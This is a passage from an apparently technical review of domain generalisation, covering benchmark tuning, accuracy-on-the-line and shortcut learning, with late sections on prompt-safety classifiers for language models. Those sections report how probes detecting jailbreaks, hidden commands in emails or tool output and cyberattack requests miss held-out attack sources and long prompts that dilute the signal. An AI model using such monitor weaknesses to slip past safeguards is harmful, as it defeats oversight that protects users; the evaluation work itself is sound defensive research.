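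The choice of tuning environment also affects the environment gap. Koh and colleagues' tissue classifier scored 98.7% on familiar hospitals when they tuned it there, and 93.2% when they tuned it on the unseen validation hospital. The gap was 33 points in the first case and 23 in the second, with the same data and training method.

A team with dozens of environments can set several aside for validation and several more for testing. If a team with six hospitals uses one for validation and one for testing, it has four left for training and only one test environment ($K = 1$). It will usually do better to tune on held-out patients from the training hospitals and use each hospital once as the test. An environment that has influenced the settings no longer counts as unseen, and its score belongs with the validation results.

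### Differences between random seeds

Two training runs with the same data and settings can give different classifiers because a random seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. For the tissue dataset, Koh and colleagues averaged ten runs per method because the results varied so much between seeds. ERM's accuracy at the unseen hospital averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so two ERM runs that differ only in their seed will typically be about 7 points apart.

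Group DRO, which gives more weight to the training environment with the highest loss, averaged 68.4% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. This is 1.9 points below ERM, but the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so these runs do not show which method is better. Lowering that standard error to 1 point would take more than 90 runs of each method. CORAL, which makes the network's internal features vary in similar ways across environments, averaged 59.5%, nearly 11 points below ERM. That gap is more than three standard errors, so differences between seeds alone are unlikely to explain it. But all these runs used the same test hospital, and extra seeds can't show whether CORAL would also do worse at another.

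Variation between seeds differs greatly across datasets. When ERM predicted names in source code from new repositories, the standard deviation was only 0.1 points, so a 1-point difference there is far larger than the seed noise. Published standard deviations and standard errors are easy to confuse. Koh and colleagues report the standard deviation between runs, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report the standard error of the average, which is smaller.

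### ERM and specialised methods since DomainBed

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) later improved ERM itself by changing the training procedure while still minimising the average loss. It trains until accuracy on validation data from the training environments stops improving, then retrains with the validation data included. It also starts from a network with stronger pretraining, fits the new last layer before adjusting the others, and averages the network's weights over the course of training.

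On five of the DomainBed datasets (all but the two based on MNIST), these changes raised average accuracy from 64.2% to 68.9% with ResNet-50, a standard image network. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 68.1%, but ERM++ had the advantage of better pretrained weights and retraining on the validation data. Without the retraining, it scored 67.7%. With ViT-B, a more recent type of network, the average rose from 61.1% to 78.6%. Part of that gain, too, comes from the pretrained weights rather than from a better way of learning from several environments. Adding a specialised method to ERM++ with ResNet-50 gained at most another 0.5 points, whereas adding the same methods to plain ERM had gained up to about 4.

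Dong and colleagues ran a similar comparison for classifiers that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with eight specialised methods and ERM, and tuned all of them on validation data from the training environments. They conclude that the specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM and that none is consistently best. MBCD had the highest average for recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, but came last on the motor faults, below ERM.

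Some of their results show more than a "marginal" improvement. One method, MOOSA, had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training environments, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. Eight of the ten use the same two video datasets with different combinations of signals, so they are not independent. The 8.3-point improvement was on the motor faults, where MOOSA beat ERM by 8.8, 9.1, 8.7 and 6.8 points in the four operating conditions. ERM's accuracy varied so much between these conditions that its average has a standard error of about 9 points. But the difference between the two methods was nearly constant, with a standard error of only about 0.5 points if the four conditions are treated as independent. Comparing methods environment by environment can therefore detect an improvement that two separate averages would hide.

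MOOSA adds training tasks that need no labels, such as predicting one signal's features from another's. It also scored about 4 points higher than ERM on the kitchen activities when both trained in a single kitchen. Its advantage may therefore come more from combining video and sound better than from comparing environments.

Results for phone sensors are closer to those of DomainBed. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) classified activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. In more than 410,000 experiments, they held out either a whole dataset or one phone position on the body. They compared ERM with twelve other training objectives on four kinds of network. None had a statistically significant average improvement over ERM in either test. The largest improvement on new datasets was 0.8 points,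 from ERM++.

Combining several changes helped more. The best combination for new datasets was 2.9 points more accurate than plain ERM, and the best one for new phone positions was 4.9 points more accurate. Both used ERM++ and a module that adapts the network's filters to each input, and the second also used pretraining without labels. Napoli and Borin tuned each combination on the training environments alone, but ranked all 260 by accuracy in the test environments. The winners' margins are therefore probably somewhat too large, for the same reason that tuning on the test environment inflates a score.

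They also measured how much accuracy developers lose by not knowing when to stop training. They saved each network every 100 steps for 10,000 steps, then compared the version that was most accurate in the training environments with the version that was most accurate in the test environment. For ten leading combinations that changed the objective, the pretraining and the network together, the average gain over ERM on new datasets was 2.3 points with the first version and 4.3 with the second. For new phone positions, the gains were 2.0 and 7.6 points. Some of that difference is luck, because the second version is chosen for the highest of 100 scores on the test data. Even a perfect selection rule based on the training environments would probably recover only part of the difference.

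## Does accuracy in seen environments predict accuracy in unseen ones?

Developers who tune classifiers on familiar environments assume that the ones that do best there will also do best in unseen environments. If that were reliably true, a test set from unseen environments would help little in choosing between classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the main evidence for this assumption. It compared accuracy in seen and unseen environments for more than 3,000 trained models.

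### A straight line through many models

Miller and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy under familiar conditions against its accuracy under new conditions. Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $a$ of the area to its left. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so on an ordinary scale a straight trend has to bend or stop near the top. The probit scale stretches the ends, so a rise from 98% to 99% covers about the same distance as one from 50% to 61%.

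On this scale, the points often fell close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in unseen scores that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New conditions | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | A new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
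| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data kept it on the same line relating accuracy in seen environments to accuracy in unseen ones. On the camera-trap pictures, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so two models with the same accuracy at familiar cameras can differ at new ones if only one was pretrained.

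Under some shifts, accuracy in the seen environment predicted accuracy in the unseen one poorly. Among models that were 95% accurate on tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test pictures also weakened the relation, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the pictures, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

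They explain the line with a simple model of two equally common classes, each a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. The clouds have centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. In the new environment, the centres become $\pm(\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one, and the spread becomes $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier that divides the space at right angles to a direction $u$ of length one, the probit accuracy is the distance from the boundary to a class centre, divided by the spread. It follows that

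$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{unseen}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{seen}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,u\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The last term is the deviation from that line. It is almost always small in high dimensions, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand. The result therefore requires the shift to be unrelated to the features the classifier uses. If $\Delta$ points against those features, as it would when a shortcut reverses, the last term can be large.

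### Ranking and level

A classifier can lie exactly on the line that relates seen accuracy to unseen accuracy and still be much less accurate in unseen environments. For example, if the line has a slope of 0.5 and passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, a classifier on the line with 90% accuracy in seen environments has only 70% in unseen ones.

| Classifier | Seen environments | Unseen environment | Gap in points |
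|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 66.3% | 13.7 |
| B | 90.0% | 73.9% | 16.1 |
| C | 98.0% | 84.8% | 13.2 |

The correlation is perfect and the ranking is the same in both columns, yet C makes more than seven times as many errors in the unseen environment. Someone who only wants the best of the three can use the seen-environment scores. A hospital that needs to know how often C will be wrong cannot, unless somebody has already located the line for hospitals like it, which takes labelled cases from such hospitals. (Retraining, described earlier, can separate unfamiliar conditions from harder cases.)

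Even the ranking of classifiers is reliable only when their accuracies are far apart. Suppose $R^2$ is 0.98 and the unseen scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. The scores then typically fall about 0.07 from the fitted line, or about 2 percentage points at an accuracy of 80%. Part of that is sampling noise in the test sets. But no specialised method beat ERM's average in DomainBed by as much as 2 points, so a strong correlation across hundreds of models can't show whether one of these methods is better than ERM.

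### When higher seen accuracy goes with lower unseen accuracy

The line can slope downwards, as it does on Colored MNIST. Shape is 75% accurate everywhere, while colour is 85% accurate on the pooled training data but 10% in the test environment. If a classifier follows colour on a randomly chosen share $p$ of the images and shape on the rest, its accuracy is $75+10p$ per cent in the seen environments and $75-65p$ per cent in the unseen one. Each point gained in the seen environments therefore comes with a loss of 6.5 points in the unseen one. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) reports the same negative relation for networks trained on this dataset, and warns against using validation accuracy to choose among them.

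Colored MNIST is artificial, and large studies of real data had reported no such trade-off between accuracy in seen and unseen environments. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found one in the tissue images from WILDS. The study started with ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different random seeds. It retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data (epochs), which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, the classifiers that were more accurate at familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one.

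These classifiers had very similar accuracy at the familiar hospitals, so Teney and colleagues also trained 24,000 classifiers with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. Accuracy at the familiar hospitals varied more among the 24,000. As it increased from one classifier to another, accuracy at the new hospital first rose, then fell.

The choice of models can hide this pattern. Teney and colleagues plotted only the ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical band, with almost equal seen accuracy and widely varying unseen accuracy. The differences between networks were large enough to hide the downward trend within each. An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues had found the same band on this dataset.

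Teney and colleagues tested five more datasets and found that seen and unseen accuracy were inversely related, to varying degrees, in four. In two of these, a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds and one of research papers from different years, seen and unseen accuracy often peaked at different epochs. Developers who stop training at the best seen score would often miss the classifier that does best in the unseen environment, but to find it they would have to tune on that environment.

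Evidence from *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) is weaker. This software tests classifiers on data from several sources when the relation between source and label changes. Worst-group accuracy under familiar conditions did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy under changed conditions, but there were only five runs with different seeds. With five independent runs, an estimated correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.88 to 0.88.

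### Can a split with a rising line test for shortcuts?

In Colored MNIST the slope depends on how much the shortcut changes. Suppose colour is right in $q$ per cent of the test images instead of 10. A classifier that follows colour on a share $p$ of the images and shape on the rest is right on $75+(q-75)p$ per cent of them. If $q$ is 78, a classifier that uses only colour scores 85% in the seen environments and 78% in the unseen one, while a classifier that uses only shape scores 75% in both. The colour classifier loses more accuracy in the unseen environment but still scores higher in both, and classifiers that mix colour and shape lie on a rising line between the two. A researcher using this split to find methods that avoid shortcuts would rank a successful one last. Relying on colour lowers the unseen score only if $q$ is below 75, which makes colour less accurate than shape.

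*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives a general condition for a shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts, and proves that the line disappears when this condition holds. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by three of the same researchers, describes a similar condition, in which the relation between the shortcut and the label reverses in the new environment or becomes weak enough relative to the noise. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading domain generalisation datasets still show the rising line, and they call these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts. This may partly explain why specialised methods barely improve on ERM, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found.

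Whether a shortcut lowers the score also depends on the training environments. On Colored MNIST, the usual methods fail in environments where the relation between colour and label is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added training environments to this dataset. The difference between the worst environment and the others remained large when the added environment had a 70% relation in the original direction, but became much smaller when the added environment had the relation reversed.

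The proof establishes that a split with a rising line cannot show whether a method avoids shortcuts, but not that every split without one can. The random noise on CIFAR-10 weakened the line without reversing any shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. A benchmark designer who selects datasets only because they lack a rising line will therefore include some that don't test whether a method avoids shortcuts.

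One could reply that mild shifts are common in deployment, so a split that contains one measures something useful. If colour will predict the label correctly 78% of the time wherever the classifier is used, the colour classifier is the better choice. A 2024 study by Nastl and Hardt gives this reply some support. On tabular data, models that used every available feature did better in new environments than models restricted to features the researchers judged to be causes of the outcome.

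*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the three datasets with the largest differences. Many of the supposed causes related differently to the outcome in different environments, while many other features hardly changed. In an artificial example with one cause and several other features, a model using all the features did better than one using only the cause as long as the other features' relation to the outcome stayed the same, and worse when it reversed. A non-causal relation can be stable across every environment in a study and still not hold in a new one.

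If classifiers that are more accurate at the training hospitals also tend to be more accurate at a withheld hospital, the split can be used to estimate accuracy at hospitals like the withheld one, even if shortcuts still work there. It can't show that a classifier avoids shortcuts or predict its accuracy at a hospital where they fail. The benchmarks also can't show how common mild shifts are in deployment, because nobody sampled them at random from actual uses.

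A shortcut can also do harm even when average accuracy does not drop. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for recognising collapsed lungs from X-rays that had learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If a new hospital uses tubes as often as the old ones, the shortcut works equally well there and a split by hospital will not expose it. The shortcut fails for patients with a collapsed lung and no tube, who still need the diagnosis. A test set of patients without tubes would measure that failure directly.

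### Negative correlations inside a pooled test set

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher seen accuracy do worse. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which unseen examples each one got right. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the search selects example $j$ and 0 otherwise. For a chosen subset size $S$, the search solves

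$$\min_{s}\ \text{corr}\big(a_{\text{seen}},\,a_{\text{unseen}}(s)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j s_j=S,$$

where each $a$ lists the models' probit accuracies. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the method, OODSelect, lets $s_j$ take values between 0 and 1 and improves them in small steps. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues then calculated the correlation on models that had played no part in the selection.

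| Test set | Examples | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| VLCS (photographs) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on the selected 77%. The signs can differ because a model that does worse on the selected images can still have higher overall accuracy if it does much better on the rest. Suppose one model scores 72% on the selected images and 50% on the rest, and a second scores 68% and 90%. Their overall accuracies are then 67% and 73%.

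The search looks for negative correlations, so finding one is less surprising than it appears from the numbers. Testing on separate models guards well against chance, and the result also held for the X-rays when those models came from different network families. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlation.

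Wrong labels in the test set are harder to rule out. If an X-ray with two possible labels is mislabelled, a model that recognises the true condition is marked wrong, so better models score lower on such images. If wrong labels were the main cause, one would expect a negative correlation among the most misclassified examples too. The absence of one counts against this explanation, but some of the selected examples may still be mislabelled.

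It is also unclear what the selected examples have in common. The selected camera-trap pictures tended to show partly hidden animals or infrared scenes, while many of the others showed a centred animal in daylight. Among the X-rays, 68% of the subset and 61% of the full test set fell into one category of pleural conditions (those of the lining around the lungs). A hospital could not use this modest difference to tell which patients are at risk. Choosing the images farthest from the training data in CLIP's representation did not reproduce the negative correlations, so the distance checks described earlier would probably miss these subsets.

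For models that combine images and text and had no training on the task's own data, however, accuracies on familiar and selected examples were positively correlated, from 0.62 to 1.00 depending on the dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues do not take this as evidence of robustness. Either these models had not learned the shortcuts that the other models learned from their training data, or their pretraining had already included both sets of examples.

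### Checks for a new test set

Someone who builds a test set can start by plotting many models' accuracy in seen and unseen environments on probit axes. The models should vary in network, pretraining, random seed and length of training. Each network's epochs need a separate curve so that differences between networks do not hide a trend. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues added models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%, which took 610 models for the tissue images and 1,010 for VLCS. Few teams can train that many large networks, but retraining only the last layer, as Teney and colleagues did, takes much less compute.

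The slope limits what we can conclude from the test set. If it is positive, the set can help forecast accuracy in similar environments, but a high score is not evidence that a method avoids shortcuts. If it is negative, choosing models by their accuracy in seen environments will select the wrong ones, and the designer should find out whether a shortcut or noisy labels are responsible. A flat line at low accuracy means no model transfers well, so the set cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones. Refitting the line to only the most accurate models is also useful, because developers will choose among those.

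Where a rising line exists, a new method's height above it is more informative than its raw score. On the invented line with slope 0.5, a classifier with 90% seen accuracy should score 73.9% in the unseen environment, so one that scores 78% is about 4 points above the line. A classifier with 95% seen accuracy and 79.5% unseen accuracy has a higher unseen score but is only on the line. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses a related calculation to compare unseen test sets for language models. It removes the part of each unseen score that seen performance predicts, then correlates what remains across test sets. A positive correlation would mean that models scoring above the prediction on one set tend to do so on the other.

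Finally, the designer should repeat the plot within each environment, class and recorded group, such as patients with and without a chest tube. When nobody recorded the relevant groups, a search like OODSelect can help, if separate models confirm the result and someone checks the labels of the selected examples. Accuracy on a subset found this way does not predict accuracy at any hospital, because the search chose the examples based on how the models performed on them.

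## What have held-out environments revealed about classifiers in use?

Companies that run language models often screen incoming prompts with a classifier that labels each one malicious or benign. Malicious prompts include requests for dangerous help, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and commands hidden in an email or document that the model reads while doing a task for a user. In the workshop paper *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested such classifiers on prompts from sources absent from their training data. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, and so has a commercial interest in how people judge these products.

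### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets test the same kind of attack with the same instructions, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 environments.

The main classifier is a linear probe. When the language model Llama-3.1-8B processes a prompt, each layer produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The probe takes the last layer's activations at the end of the user's message, multiplies each by a learned coefficient, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

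Fomin's main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one:

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{malicious}})>s(x_{\text{benign}})\big).$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe's AUC was 0.996 in 5-fold cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random, and 0.997 on held-out samples of the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld each dataset in turn. The share of malicious–benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8%.

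The AUC also fell for probes on three other language models.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Whole datasets held out | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded scores in the last row imply a gap of nearly 17 points.) Fomin generally chose the layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, so the gaps may be slightly too small.

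Six datasets have official test samples, which allow a separate comparison for each. The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Malicious | Dataset also in training | Dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
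| deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

Both scores in each row come from the same dataset, so harder prompts alone cannot explain a large gap, although the scores are from different samples. The deepset gap could also be due to chance, since its test sample has only 116 prompts.

A probe's accuracy on one new dataset is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in one held-out dataset and 42.8% in another. On a dataset of commands hidden in the output of software tools, it caught 98.9%, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Withholding a whole category of attack from training lowered accuracy on harmful requests further, from 71.1% to 44.6%.

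### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so a classifier that recognises one of them can predict the label from that alone. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts the activations into 131,072 features, of which only about 47 are active at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable concept. The dataset classifier was 89.1% accurate when it used the raw activations, as the main probe does.

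The probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of the emails in the Enron dataset, a collection of ordinary business emails, when it had not trained on them. It may have relied on a shortcut, treating email format as a sign of an attack, because many of the remaining emails in its training data came from a dataset in which every email carries an attack. Including the Enron emails in training makes the format weak evidence of an attack. This explanation is plausible, though business emails also differ from the other benign prompts in many ways.

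To find features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin compared the probe's coefficients before and after removing each dataset from training. If $w_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ with all datasets present, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its coefficient without dataset $i$, then the feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 when the classifier is trained on all the datasets. Leaving out most of the datasets, one at a time, lowers it only to about 1.9, but leaving out one particular dataset lowers it to 0.06. The feature's retention is 0.03, which means that almost all its influence depends on that dataset. A negative retention means that the coefficient changes sign, so evidence for an attack becomes evidence against one.

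Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 were for Gemma. The Llama count rises from 7 at a cutoff of 0.3 to 28 at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so someone checking only that ratio would have taken them for good attack signals.

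Low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. The mosscap dataset, which accounts for six of the shortcuts, is the only one devoted to extracting a password that a model has instructions to protect. A feature that correctly detects such attempts would lose much of its coefficient without them in training. But every prompt in this dataset comes with the same instructions, so the feature might detect those instead, and retention could be low in either case.

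Removing all 14 features lowered the average AUC on held-out datasets with both classes only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap.

Fomin also tried seven repairs. Three weighted prompts by their dataset's size or attack category, and a fourth balanced the two classes. The fifth, DANN, described earlier, trained the classifier to use features that do not identify the dataset. The sixth deleted the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, and the seventh deleted Gemma's 22 shortcut features. These repairs changed the overall score on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings, so some of them might improve with more tuning.

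The largest loss came from deleting the 16 directions that best identify the dataset. Deleting 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss was not just due to having less information. Detection rose by 21.4 points on a dataset of malicious emails and fell by 34.4 points on the dataset of commands in tool output. Information about where a prompt came from apparently overlaps with information about whether it is an attack, and removing the first can damage the second.

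### Are single-class datasets the whole explanation?

Fomin argues that the gap is not just an artefact of building a benchmark from single-class datasets, because five datasets with both classes still had an average gap of 12.5 points, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. This average excludes a sixth mixed dataset, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are malicious.

Including BIPIA raises the reported average gap from 12.5 to 41.1 points, which does not fit the main results. If the average weights datasets by size, BIPIA's gap would have to be about 90 points. But the main probe classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly when that dataset was held out, so the gap on BIPIA cannot exceed 37 points. The 41.1 presumably comes from a different version of the probe, and the 12.5 may too. In the table of six datasets, the four that have both classes have an average gap of about 12 points, which is close to 12.5.

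The gap can therefore occur even when the test dataset contains both classes. Single-class training data could still cause part of it, since the probes in these comparisons also trained on the 11 single-class datasets and may have applied shortcuts learned there to the mixed ones. Training only on mixed datasets would show how much of the gap remains without that data. Differences between datasets in what counts as malicious may also contribute, because a probe can learn a dataset's labelling rules only by training on it.

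AUC compares malicious prompts with benign ones, so it is undefined for a dataset that has only one kind. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets before calculating it. Each dataset's scores come from a probe trained without that dataset, so the pool combines scores from 17 probes, which may not be on the same scale. For example, one probe might score a malicious prompt 0.3 and a benign one 0.1, while another scores its malicious prompt 0.9 and its benign one 0.6. Each probe ranks its own pair correctly, but in the pool the malicious prompt at 0.3 falls below the benign one at 0.6. One of the four malicious-benign pairs is then ranked wrongly, and the pooled AUC is 0.75.

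Some of the fall to 0.912 may come from such mismatches. The best threshold for flagging a prompt ranged from 0.01 for some held-out datasets to 0.73 for another. Mismatches still matter in use, because a company has to set the threshold before it has any labelled prompts from a new source.

The best classifier also depends on the kind of prompt. Fomin set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 3.0% of benign prompts, the same rate as LlamaGuard, a classifier from Meta. The probe caught 60.4% of hidden commands, compared with LlamaGuard's 27.4%, but LlamaGuard caught more of the plainly harmful requests, 97.4% to the probe's 63.9%. This threshold favours the probe slightly, because Fomin chose it using the benign test datasets.

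### What happened when hospital classifiers moved

Medical researchers had found the same kind of shortcut years earlier. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They also tested the models on X-rays from an Indiana hospital network that supplied no training data for the task.

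| Training data | New X-rays from the training source | The other training source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The classifier trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH got much of its pooled AUC of 0.931 from recognising the hospital, so its drop to 0.815 in Indiana overstates the loss in performance. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital for over 99.9% of X-rays from either source, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. Tested on each source separately, the joint classifier scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, no better than its 0.815 in Indiana.

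To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues varied how the pneumonia cases in the training set were divided between the two sources, keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the two sources had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two sources but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The increase is well established, but the fall is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

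Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When the model was already in wide use, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

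Some of that difference came from a change in the label as well as the new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the study used a different definition of when sepsis begins.

Results from later tests also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* estimated an average AUC of 0.65 from three studies. Chance could explain almost none of the variation between results, so the average poorly predicts performance at any one hospital.

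Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems during normal use. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at all four. But each health system had first adjusted the model using its own past patients, so the study measured performance on later patients at the same health systems, not how well the unadjusted model would work at a new hospital.

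Even after this adjustment, the threshold needed to catch a given share of sepsis cases varied between health systems. To catch 60% of cases, it had to be 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have missed more cases. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system.

Performance can also fall within a single hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a COVID-19 classifier for chest X-rays at one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second group, whose data were collected up to January 2022. The two periods overlapped, so the lower score cannot be attributed to time alone.

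### From short prompts to long ones at Google

A split by dataset can expose a failure on long prompts only if some of the datasets contain long prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind met this problem while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. Google DeepMind trained them on short prompts, with attacks of fewer than 10,000 tokens, but users can send about a million tokens at once.

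Kramár and colleagues built long test prompts by combining short ones with large amounts of public code. Training and validation included no long prompts, except for the probe in the last row of the table below, which was also trained on them. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Probe | What determines the score | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
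|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | Weighted average, with learned weights | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| MultiMax | Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Rolling attention | Highest weighted average in any 10 tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | Weighted average, with learned weights | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The linear probe fails because averaging dilutes the evidence. A request of 90 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes one ten-thousandth of the average. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a longer benign prompt is more likely to contain a token that happens to score high. If each token had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of causing a false alarm, the false alarm rate would be 0.01% for prompts of 1,000 tokens and about 9% for prompts of 900,000. Rolling attention reduces both problems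 because a short attack can fill a window of 10 tokens, while a single odd token usually cannot.

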